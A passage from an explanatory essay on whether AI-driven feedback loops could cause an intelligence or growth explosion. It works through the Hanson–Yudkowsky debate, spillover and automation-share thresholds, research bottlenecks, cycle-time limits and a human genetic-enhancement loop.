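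Hanson answers that knowledge does leak, and more so over time. The ancestors of all present life seem to have eliminated every other form of life, whereas farming and industry left large gains for those who adopted them later. He lists conditions that keep competitors close together, such as shared standards, suppliers who profit from the leader's success, and products whose quality depends on many small choices rather than a few crucial ones. He expected AI to meet these conditions as it became commercial, because developers who share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. In the debate, he gave less than a 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

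Yudkowsky conceded that a distributed explosion was "not completely unthinkable", partly because chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to publish their code. He still leaned towards a local one, because he thought sufficiently large gains from self-improvement would outweigh everything else. For example, if someone found a trick that led to superintelligence within five seconds, no competitor would find it in the same five seconds.

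He also noted that a distributed explosion need not include people. AIs could trade improvements with one another, but nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, and even a good brain-computer interface might not change that. The whole-economy view therefore gives less support to the biological loop than it first appears to, since the economy could speed up while people became a smaller and smaller part of it.

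### The evidence by late 2026

Hanson would expect AI developers to depend on one another and on the wider economy, and rivals to match each advance soon. Yudkowsky would expect one project to get ahead through its own improvements, which others could not copy.

AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. The leading developers need vast numbers of chips made by other companies, whereas Yudkowsky imagined that an unnoticed AI in a small project could take off. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and that developers pay for their research largely with outside investors' money. Important ideas have also spread between companies. Google researchers published the transformer, and competitors built their models on it. Several companies now have models close to the best available.

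Hanson was less successful in predicting how AI would work. He was right that it would need to inherit an enormous amount of human knowledge, and language models get theirs from human writing. But he favoured hand-built databases and dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Developers train language models in a way that is much closer to the approach he dismissed.

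The economy as a whole has not visibly sped up. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine-tenths reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The loop is easier to see inside AI companies, where better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a loop could speed up AI even if it had little effect on GDP. This counts against the claim that only the whole economy can be the loop, although the companies still rely on the rest of the economy for chips, electricity and money.

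METR found that progress had sped up more at Anthropic than across all developers, which gives some support to the idea of one project pulling ahead. But it doesn't show that Anthropic's rivals can't catch up.

Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to test, mainly because its conditions have probably not yet occurred. He expected a project to pull ahead of its competitors once its improvements sustained one another, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI is still below that threshold. They warn that if AI crosses it, even small differences in skill between companies could become large differences in power. A better test would be whether the leader's advantage kept growing after AI crossed the threshold, and whether competitors could still copy its improvements within a few months.

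## Whether loops in different technologies add up

Hanson described cycles in which each tool helps to improve the next, but he gave no way to calculate whether a particular cycle would run away or die down. Davidson and colleagues have since modelled technologies as a network, in which progress in one field can speed up research in others, and derived the condition under which the whole network explodes. This can happen even if progress in every technology would slow down on its own.

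### Two technologies that help each other

Take two fields, each with a fixed staff of human researchers, and let A₁ and A₂ be the levels of their technologies. Research in each field gets harder as that field advances, and easier as the other field advances:

growth rate of A₁ = δ₁ · A₁^(−β₁) · A₂^(φ₁)

growth rate of A₂ = δ₂ · A₂^(−β₂) · A₁^(φ₂)

The exponent φ (phi), called the spillover, measures how strongly progress in one technology speeds up research in another. If φ₁ is 0.5, a 1% improvement in the second technology speeds up research on the first by 0.5%.

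AI does none of the research at this stage of the model, so a better technology doesn't bring in more researchers. Progress in a technology taken on its own would then accelerate only if its β were negative, meaning each advance made the next one easier to find. In chip research, as in most fields, each advance has made the next one harder to find.

To see what spillovers change, follow one improvement around the loop. A 1% gain in the second technology speeds up research on the first by φ₁%. The first technology can then advance by φ₁/β₁% before harder ideas bring its growth rate back to where it was. That advance helps the second technology in the same way, so the original 1% comes back as

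(φ₁/β₁) × (φ₂/β₂) %

If more than 1% comes back, the next trip around the loop starts with a larger gain, and growth accelerates. The two technologies therefore explode together if

φ₁φ₂ > β₁β₂

This example uses real estimates of β but invented spillovers. The first technology is computer hardware, with a β of 0.2, and the second has a β of 3.1, the estimate for research in general. The two βs multiply to 0.62. Spillovers of 0.5 in each direction multiply to only 0.25, so growth slows down. Spillovers of 0.8 in each direction are just enough, because they multiply to 0.64, slightly more than 0.62.

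If both technologies had a β of 0.2, the product of the spillovers would only have to exceed 0.04, so two spillovers of 0.21 would be enough. The product would have to exceed 9.6 if both had a β of 3.1. A field in which ideas quickly get harder to find therefore has a much better chance of contributing to an explosion if it is paired with a technology like hardware.

The spillovers also have to run both ways. Computers might help genetics a great deal, but if genetics didn't help computers, φ₁φ₂ would be zero and there would be no loop. In the biological example, genetics helps computers only through the people it produces.

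### Larger networks

With more than two technologies, an improvement in one can feed back to it by many routes, some of them long. Davidson and colleagues represent these effects with a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each technology. Each entry gives the percentage increase in the row technology's rate of improvement when the column technology gets 1% better. The diagonal entries describe each technology's effect on its own improvement, so they equal 1 − β, the exponent from the growth equation. The other entries are the spillovers.

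If M is this matrix and ρ(M) its largest eigenvalue, growth is explosive when

ρ(M) > 1

In the example with spillovers of 0.8, suppose hardware gets 1% better and the other technology gets 0.258% better. Hardware then improves 1.006% faster, and the other technology improves 0.259% faster. For this mix of gains, each technology's speed of improvement rises by 1.006 times as much as its level, and that ratio is the largest eigenvalue. Because speed rises slightly more than level, both growth rates rise slowly. With spillovers of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 0.88, so growth slows.

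Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar rule for research groups. For a single loop, Burtsev defines a "reproduction number",

R = χa/σ

where a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder. When R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. Spending more on research speeds up progress but does not move the threshold, just as computing power did not move it in the growth equation.

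Burtsev then uses a matrix to represent how several laboratories contribute to one another, and finds that they can pass the threshold together even when none passes it alone. In an invented example, three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain 0.2 from each of the other two. The total for each is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

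In Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that shared a lot took 2.8 years to get from a threshold for human-level AI to one for much more capable AI. Three that shared little took 6.1 years, although they put in more research effort. Burtsev chose the strength of the links for illustration, so the figures show how sharing could matter but don't measure how much it does.

Links between technologies are probably weaker than links between AI laboratories. A laboratory can often use a rival's training method almost unchanged, whereas a chip factory has no direct use for a better gene-editing method. Burtsev's result is therefore weak evidence about whether computing and genetics would pass the threshold together.

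Burtsev's condition is local, meaning it describes a system at one moment. If research gets harder fast enough, R can rise above 1 and later fall below it, so the acceleration ends by itself. But if the βs and spillovers are constant, as in the two-technology example, a network that passes the threshold stays past it.

### When AI does part of the research

Automation changes the condition for a single technology. Let f be the automation share, the fraction of a field's research tasks that AI does, and suppose for now that the only AI available is the kind the field itself improves. Research effort is then

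(human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

If AI labour grows in proportion to A, the field's growth rate is proportional to A^(f−β), where f is the share of research tasks that AI does. Growth accelerates when f is greater than β, so β no longer has to be negative. In hardware, where β is 0.2, AI would have to do more than 20% of the research tasks for growth to accelerate. In software, where β is about 1, even full automation only just reaches the threshold, which fits Forethought's even odds for that loop.

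AI also connects fields that have no direct spillovers. Better chips provide more AI workers for software research, drug research and factories alike, and progress in any of those can lead back to more or better AI. Davidson and colleagues include these links in a model of the whole economy with four sectors, each with its own automation share: the production of goods and services (f_Y), software research (f_S), hardware research (f_H) and all other research (f_A). Growth is explosive if

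f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Here 1−α is labour's share of the economy's income, which they put at 0.6. They use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other research.

The condition makes sense if one thinks of a single pool of AI labour. Its size is the efficiency of the software, times the performance that a dollar buys in chips, times the amount of money invested in chips. Suppose the pool grows by 1%. Then:

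- Software research gets f_S% more effort, which is enough to sustain f_S/β_S% better software.
- Hardware research gets f_H% more effort, which sustains f_H/β_H% better chips for the same money.
- Other research sustains f_A/β_A% higher productivity across the economy. Some of the extra output goes into machines and buildings, which raise output again, and dividing by 0.6 allows for this.
- AI workers in ordinary production add f_Y% to output. (Labour accounts for only 60% of output, but the extra machines and buildings make up the difference.)

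Spending on chips rises in proportion to output, so the last two effects also enlarge the pool. The sum of the four effects is the percentage by which the pool grows in response to each 1% added to it. If that sum is more than 1%, the pool grows by a larger percentage each time around the loop.

With the estimates filled in, the condition is

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1

In this model, the loops literally add up. If AI did 30% of the work in ordinary production, 30% of software research and 10% of hardware research, the terms would be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. None of them reaches 1, but the total is 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues give the same rule for a single improving technology with several feedback loops, which is to multiply the strengths of the links along each loop and then add the results.

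Forethought reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. It argues that AI progress as a whole is more likely to accelerate than the odds for any one loop suggest, because progress can draw on software, chip technology and chip production at once. The odds for the three loops are not independent, since all three depend on AI being able to replace skilled people. If they were independent, the chance of at least one loop accelerating alone would be 96.5%. The sum in the formula provides a separate reason for Forethought's conclusion, because loops that all fall short alone can pass the threshold together.

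### What can take the place of what

The coefficients imply that automating one percentage point of hardware research does as much as automating five points of software research or ordinary production, or about nine points of other research. Hardware research has the largest effect because its ideas have been getting harder to find only slowly. To keep progress steady, researchers have to increase their effort by about 15% for each doubling of hardware performance, double it for each doubling in software, and multiply it by more than eight for each doubling in other research.

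The table gives the share of the work AI would have to do to bring the total to 1, assuming it did the same share in every sector listed and none elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues give this threshold for automation everywhere, for software and hardware research together, and for hardware alone. The other thresholds follow from their condition.

| Where AI does part of the work | Share needed |
|---|---|
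| Everywhere | 13% |
| Everywhere except software research | 15% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Everywhere except hardware research | 39% |
| Ordinary production and other research | 65% |
| Software research alone | 100% |
| Other research alone | No share is enough |

Leaving AI out of hardware research triples the threshold, while leaving it out of software research barely changes it. That supports the textbook choice of faster computers as the model case. But the threshold without AI in hardware research is still only 39%, so AI doesn't have to design better chips for growth to explode. AI does still need chips, because in every row it runs on computers that the economy buys. When AI is left out of hardware research, people keep improving those computers without its help.

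Medicine, materials and genetics belong to "other research". Even if AI did all of that work, the total would reach only 0.54, so these fields can't cause an explosion by themselves. They can help a network cross the threshold, and fully automating them would reduce the automation needed in hardware research by about 11 percentage points. The claim that any technology would do is therefore true only in the weak sense that almost any technology can contribute, though some contribute much more than others.

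Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics supports part of this ranking. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even if AI did no research. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not produce it alone. In the condition above, full automation of ordinary production brings the total to exactly 1, which gives rapid but steady growth. Among the fields of research, only hardware can pass the threshold alone.

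In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their results for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues state that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in final goods production. The condition gives a ratio of five for goods and about nine for other research, and the second is closer to the number they quote.

They also find that automation has a larger effect as it nears the threshold. If AI did 8% of the tasks in every sector, the economy's long-run growth rate would double. Another five percentage points would make growth explosive. Each gain produces a further gain that is a fraction of its size, which produces another in turn, and their sum rises steeply as that fraction nears 1.

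### Abler people are missing from the model

In the model, technology can increase the supply of AI labour, but the number and ability of people are set outside the model. A breakthrough in genetics can therefore feed back into the loop only by making the economy more productive, which pays for more chips. So a low score for other research isn't evidence against the idea that genetics could produce better researchers.

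To include that idea, the model would need human ability as another quantity that grows, and an estimate of how much more research people get done for each advance in genetics. Genetics would also need its own β, because 3.1 is an average for the whole economy and individual fields can differ a lot from it. The model would also have to include how much faster genetic research goes with better computers, and what share of researchers had benefited from genetic advances at any given time. And it would need a delay, since children take decades to become researchers.

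Increasing people's ability also matters less in this model as AI takes over more of the work. If people do all of the research, doubling everyone's ability doubles the research effort. If AI does 90% of the tasks, human labour has an exponent of 0.1, and doubling everyone's ability raises research effort by 7%. A genetic loop that started after AI had automated most research would add little to research effort, at least if effort follows that formula.

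### How much depends on the estimates

The 13% threshold for automation everywhere depends mostly on the estimate of r for hardware. If that r were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 40%. The estimates of r for software covered earlier range from 0.4 to 3.6, but over that range the threshold for automation everywhere falls only from 14% to 10%.

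Thinking quite possibly accounts for only half of the contribution to chip research, which would make r 2.5. The estimate of 5 also includes progress that chips owe to other fields. A network model would count that progress as spillovers, so including it in hardware's own returns makes hardware look more self-sufficient than it is. Moving it would weaken the hardware term but strengthen the links from other fields, so the total might not change much.

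The estimates also come from a period when research staffs grew gradually. Trammell's objection about parallelization applies to every research sector in the condition, because each term assumes that its field could make good use of any number of AI researchers.

Other loops are even harder to measure. When Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops to their model of AI progress, they need five more numbers, and they find little direct evidence for one of them, how much output rises as AI improves. They calibrate only the simpler model without these loops, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They leave a version with separate software and hardware research for future work.

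### Bottlenecks

The most important objection is that the formula for research effort multiplies human labour by AI labour, so enough AI can make up for any shortage of people. If AI does 13% of the tasks, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises total effort sixfold, and further increases raise it without limit, even though people still do the other 87% and work no faster.

That is hard to believe if every task is necessary. If a laboratory can analyse its data instantly but still takes a year to collect them, it will not finish many more studies. Data collection is then a bottleneck, because more of another input cannot replace it. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this point about AI in a 2019 paper. Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarise the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Bottlenecks may limit how much automation raises growth, but growth could still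 explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) calculates how much bottlenecks matter. In its model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. A parameter, θ, controls how well a surplus in one task makes up for a shortage in another. At θ = 0, the model gives the multiplying formula that Davidson and colleagues use. At θ = −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks, so the slowest tasks limit it most.

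Suppose that θ is −1 and a third of the budget goes to machines. If the machines became infinitely good at everything they do now, progress would speed up by a factor of only

(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25

If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes, buildings and materials made up the rest, the factor would be 1.44. Improving AI at a fixed set of tasks soon achieves very little, because the remaining tasks take nearly all the time and money.

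Progress speeds up much more if AI takes over more of the human tasks. With infinitely good AI, the factor becomes (⅔ρ)^(−2), where ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. If AI took over a quarter of them, progress would be 4 times as fast as now. If it took over 90%, progress would be 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up, which is still not an explosion, would require even infinitely good AI to take over slightly more than half of them, far more than 13%.

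Jones takes the value of −1 from a study that found it typical across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared research teams with different people on them and did not observe machines taking over tasks, so it is indirect evidence about AI. He also points out that a computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but he and his fellow economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster.

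Bottlenecks differ between fields. Jones expects superintelligent AI to do much more for pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than for drug development or particle physics, where much of it is experiment. Genetics is closer to drug development. Software may also have a bottleneck, the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an intelligence explosion requires that research labour can easily replace this computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call their attempt to measure whether it can inconclusive.

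Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They calculate that infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by at most about 2% in the range they find plausible. Infinite productivity in all thinking work that could be done at a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise it by 18%.

The 18% is low partly because the calculation leaves everything else unchanged, including what the replaced workers do. In Benjamin Jones's model, the laboratory spends the money it saves on the tasks that are still slow. If the calculation for thinking work similarly moved the replaced workers to the remaining jobs, and they were as good at those jobs as the people already doing them, the gain would rise from 18% to 78%, but it would still happen only once.

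### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important and that the 13% threshold ignores them. They explain that, with bottlenecks, a growing supply of AI workers makes the tasks AI already does less important, and the growth from adding workers trails off. But they argue that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

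Combining Benjamin Jones's result with the growth equation gives a rough idea of how fast automation has to go. When θ is −1 and AI is extremely good at its tasks, halving the share of tasks left to people makes research four times as fast. Each doubling of a technology slows research by a factor of 2^β. To keep the growth rate from falling, the share left to people therefore has to shrink by about 7% for each doubling in hardware, 29% for each doubling in software, and 66% for each doubling in other research. Growth accelerates only if the share shrinks faster than that. So bottlenecks make acceleration harder in every field, but hardware still needs the least automation per doubling.

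Automation has kept spreading to new tasks for decades. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that period, the share of income that went to the owners of machines and other capital rose only from 35% to 42%. Giving machines new tasks raised that share, but machines also got better at the tasks they already did, which made those tasks a smaller part of total costs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved their existing machines, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

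Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks machines did by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as they estimated, several of their results become much weaker. The broad pattern still helps in interpreting the 13% threshold. In the condition, f is the share of total costs that comes from AI's tasks, so simply counting tasks can be misleading. Machines took over nearly half of all tasks in seventy years, but their share of total costs rose by only seven percentage points.

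Bottlenecks also change how much abler people would speed up research. In the multiplying formula, people matter less as AI takes over more tasks. But in Benjamin Jones's model, when AI is extremely good at its own tasks, human work sets the pace, and doubling people's ability doubles the speed of research even if AI does 90% of the tasks. So the assumption of bottlenecks, which weakens the machine loops most, also makes the strongest case for improving people. This holds only where the bottleneck is human thinking, because abler geneticists would still have to wait for mice to grow up.

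### Six years, or several decades

To see how quickly an explosion could happen, Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. The simulation reaches infinity within six years. This case meets the condition for an explosion because full automation of software research brings the total to 1, and the remaining sectors add 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 0.33, most of it from hardware.

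The six years should not be read as a forecast, because the simulation ignores bottlenecks and begins with software research already fully automated, which is still a long way off even at Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration" in their summary, and describe their results as "a statement about possibility".

Passing the threshold by a small margin could also lead to a very slow explosion. If AI improves a single technology without human help, with a β of 0.95 and a first doubling that takes two years, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take almost 59 years in total. Davidson and colleagues note that the explosion might take many decades in an economy just past the threshold.

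Jones and Tonetti's simulations show how much the answer depends on bottlenecks. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In their fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Each doubling of research effort then yields about 3.3 doublings in what machines can do, which is not far below the estimate for hardware. Growth becomes explosive in that case if AI eventually takes over every task, but income doesn't reach infinity until around 2060. Charles Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of bottlenecks have gone.

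## How long one turn of each loop takes

A gain in AI speeds up research only after it has gone all the way around the loop. Engineers have to finish and install a new chip, or finish training a new model, before it can help develop its successor. The growth equation leaves out this delay by treating progress as continuous. Ord compares the loop to a microphone picking up sound from a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, and the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but steps in AI research can last months or years.

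If gains arrive in steps and the cycle time is fixed, ability cannot become infinite by any given date, because only finitely many turns fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that ability, A, starts at 1 and grows at the rate A². If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the gain of A² instead arrives only at the end of each unit, ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is still far faster than exponential growth.

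### Two conditions for reaching infinity

Cycle times can also shrink, so Ord works out how fast they would have to. He proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

- the cycle times of all the turns, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite number
- the gains from all the turns, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, add up to infinity

If the cycle times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many turns fit before a fixed date and raise ability past every finite level. Both conditions are needed. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns fit before any date, so ability is still finite then. If the gains add up to a finite number, ability stays below a ceiling however many turns there are.

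Cycle times of ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on (1/2ⁿ for the nth turn) add up to one year. Cycle times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on (1/n) also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, as in one of Moravec's examples. A loop with these cycle times never reaches infinity, whatever it gains on each turn. A loop can meet the second condition even if each turn adds less than the one before, because gains of 1/n add up to infinity. Gains of 1/2ⁿ don't meet it, because they never add up to more than 1.

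A loop that easily meets one condition can still fail because of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes time 1/n and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. This loop never reaches infinity. In another, the nth turn adds only 1/n to ability, but it takes time 1/n^1.01, which shrinks very slightly faster, and the loop does reach infinity. In practice, though, the first loop grows much faster. If time is measured in years and ability starts at 1, the first loop's ability reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second loop takes about a hundred years to reach infinity, and after fifty it has gained only about 69 units.

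Yudkowsky's series for faster chips meets both conditions, since the design times add up to four years and the speed keeps doubling. This favours the textbook example, because faster processors directly shorten the next turn, whereas more or better researchers mainly increase what each turn achieves. No increase of that kind can produce infinite growth if every turn takes the same time.

Shrinking doubling times therefore don't necessarily mean that AI's ability will reach infinity at some date. Suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and after a year AI is about 310 times as capable. Its ability is still finite at every date, because every cycle takes one month. In the standard equation, by contrast, all growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic, so it reaches infinity at some date. Ord concludes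 that once a model includes steps, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is the normal case.

### What a minimum cycle time does

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycle times can shrink to zero. Any minimum rules out infinite growth in a finite time but allows very fast growth. Suppose no turn in Yudkowsky's series can take less than a month. The first five turns take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so computers are 32 times as fast after almost four years. The next turn would have taken about three weeks, but with the minimum it takes a month, as does every later turn. Speed then doubles every month, so computers become 4,096 times as fast each year.

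An intelligence explosion might pass through similar phases. In Ord's account, progress starts exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the cycle time falls and growth accelerates. When the cycle time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, until AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. That limit could be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows, because silicon chips, neural networks or the supply of training data might reach their limits first. The fast phase is exponential only if each turn improves AI by a fixed percentage, which Ord finds plausible. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, AI would improve at a constant speed.

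Burtsev finds a related limit in a model with a built-in delay. In that model, one improvement leads to at most R times as much improvement a cycle later, however many researchers and chips a company adds. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. A one-month cycle would raise the maximum to about 130-fold.

The length of a cycle limits how quickly improvements multiply, but AI can still change a great deal within one cycle. In Burtsev's most explosive simulation, the delay is half a year, yet AI goes from a threshold for human-level ability to one for much greater ability in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without the feedback loop. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the simulation shows only that a delay of months does not rule out an abrupt change.

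The same reasoning applies to the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches infinity within six years. Their equations are smooth and have no minimum cycle time. If training a new model always took at least three months, at most 24 models could be trained in succession in six years. Growth could not become infinite, though 24 large improvements in a row might be hard to distinguish from an explosion while they were happening.

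Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His theorem alone doesn't establish that, because it rules out only an infinite explosion. He notes in the paper that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### From seconds to decades

Cycle times differ enormously between loops. In the shortest on Ord's list, which takes seconds, an AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and instructions, and immediately start using the new version. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a full training run at about three months and the gap between successive leading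 models, at the time of writing, at one to two years.

At the other extreme, Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to take decades. Lithography uses light to print circuits onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. EUV took roughly 35 years to go from first images to mass production. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, dates the first images to the mid-1980s, when Hiroo Kinoshita projected them in Japan. Chipmakers began using ASML's EUV machines for high-volume production in 2019, according to the company's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*. ASML spent more than €6 billion on its own EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. ASML's pages put the development time at 20 years, more than two decades, and four decades, apparently because they start counting at different points.

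One part of the hardware loop is therefore about as slow as raising a new generation of people. But transistor counts kept doubling about every two years while EUV was in development, because engineers were still improving older methods. AI could likewise design better chips for existing factories without waiting for a new kind of lithography. Two years is a more reasonable cycle time for chips as a whole, although that pace depends on someone having started the slower projects decades earlier.

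One turn of the genetic loop runs from a person's birth until that person's research produces a better method. Growing up and training take about 25 years before any research begins. The average age of parents happens to be similar, but it doesn't set the cycle time, because the people who improve genetics need not be the ones who have the next generation of children. *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration* uses worldwide data to put mothers at about 24 and fathers at about 28 when their children are born. The cycle could be much shorter only if geneticists found a way around childhood, such as editing the genes of adults.

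### The same gain at three speeds

To see how much cycle time matters, imagine three loops that differ only in cycle time. Each improves ability by 20% per turn, a percentage invented for this example.

| Cycle time | Turns in 50 years | Ability after 50 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as for training a model | 200 | about 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2 years, as for a generation of chips | 25 | about 95 |
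| 25 years, as for a generation of people | 2 | 1.44 |

The three-month loop reaches 1.44 after six months. For the 25-year loop to match the two-year loop over fifty years, each generation would have to be almost ten times as able as the last, and to match the three-month loop, about 83 million times as able. One turn of the genetic loop might well achieve more than one round of training, but hardly that much more.

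The figure for the three-month loop is also unrealistic, because it assumes that the 200th improvement is as easy to find as the first. Forethought thinks software has room to improve by about twelve powers of ten. This loop would use all of that up in 38 years, and its short cycle time would then no longer be a decisive advantage. If r is below 1, progress would slow long before that.

### When a fast loop depends on a slow one

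People keep making more and better chips while the software loop runs. In the earlier table, each doubling of software with an r of 0.67 took longer than the last, because ideas got harder to find and computing power stayed fixed. If computing power instead doubles every two years, the extra AI researchers it can run exactly make up for the harder ideas, and software keeps doubling every 12 months.

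The growth equation gives the general rule. For software to grow at a steady rate, the boost from extra computing power has to cancel the slowdown as software advances:

λ × growth rate of computing power = (β − λ) × growth rate of software

Because r is λ/β, this means that

growth rate of software = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of computing power

When r is 0.5, software ends up improving at the same rate as computing power. When r is 0.67 it improves twice as fast, and when r is 0.9 it improves nine times as fast. In every case, how fast software improves depends on how fast computing power does. If computing power began to double every four years instead of every two, software with an r of 0.67 would eventually double every two years instead of every one.

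The slow technology can also advance in rare jumps. Suppose a new kind of lithography gives AI developers ten times as much computing power. With λ at 1 and r at 0.67, software at first improves ten times as fast. The boost fades, but software has improved a hundredfold by the time its growth rate returns to its original level. So a technology that takes decades to complete one turn can account for much of the progress in a faster loop. More capable people could have a similar effect if research still needed something from them that AI could not supply.

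None of this applies if the fast loop has an r above 1. In the earlier example with an r of 2, a child born at the start would be only three years old when the equation reached infinity. Even with a minimum cycle time, the fast loop would probably run out of easy gains before that child could contribute. Slow technologies would matter again only after that, if further progress needed new chips or new ideas from outside the loop.

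A slow technology holds progress back much more when it is a necessary part of the loop. Suppose better computers help geneticists within three months, but it takes 25 years for the abler people who result to improve computers. Eliminating the three-month delay would shorten the round trip by only 1%. Even if computers and genetics together passed the threshold that Davidson and colleagues derive, growth could stay slow for a long time. If each round trip doubled an improvement's effect, that effect would still grow by less than 3% a year.

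### Why the cycle times may change

AI might make its own training faster. If researchers double the efficiency of training, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought estimates, very roughly, that software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. For training to go twice as fast too, it has to take half as long, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The whole loop therefore needs six doublings to go twice as fast, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

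Training causes a longer delay if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have had a reason to shorten their training runs. In one version of Forethought's model, software reaches infinity in 5 months if improvements take effect at once. If developers have to keep retraining the AI, it takes 16 months when the initial training run lasted 100 days, or 10 months when it lasted 30 days. Some improvements avoid the delay, such as running a finished model more efficiently or giving it better tools. But Forethought assumes developers can speed up a training run by splitting it across more chips, and warns that the delay could be much longer if they can't. Ord expects that training time will eventually reach a minimum, which would end this kind of growth before it became infinite.

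Physical loops might get shorter too. Ord accepts that AI could greatly reduce any of the cycle times on his list, but thinks each has a minimum. If AI cut the 25-year cycle in the table to five years, ability would rise 6.2-fold in fifty years instead of 1.44-fold, which is still far below the 95-fold gain of the two-year loop.

The loops with the shortest turns may not last long. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold still uses the same model, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that does one of the basic calculations in training. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. If each turn made it 20% more efficient, a loop that improved only the kernel would hit that limit on its fourth turn, within minutes if each turn took seconds.

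In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough such as a new AI architecture can restart a loop that has run out of gains, so progress could come in bursts. The time between bursts would depend on how long breakthroughs take, and a faster loop within one burst would not necessarily bring the next burst sooner.

No finite set of data can show whether growth is heading for infinity. Two loops could have the same cycle times and gains for their first twenty turns, after which one keeps getting faster and the other reaches its minimum cycle time. Ord thinks a measured acceleration is still some evidence of an explosion, but he would also want to know whether the acceleration is getting stronger and how far the cycle time can fall. Near the threshold, small measurement errors could reverse the forecast.

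The choice of measure also matters. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. If the AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, that time becomes infinite, even though its success rate may have risen only from 99% to 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, could similarly become infinite for routine computer work while the AI still lacked creativity or needed far more examples than a person to learn something new.

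## The genetic example worked through

The genetic loop runs from computers to genetic knowledge, then to more capable people, and back to better computers. At present, each link is weaker than the one before it.

### What AI has done for genetics

More than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans lies outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins. A change there leaves the proteins as they were but can alter when, where and how strongly a gene is active. Nobody could test all such changes in a laboratory.

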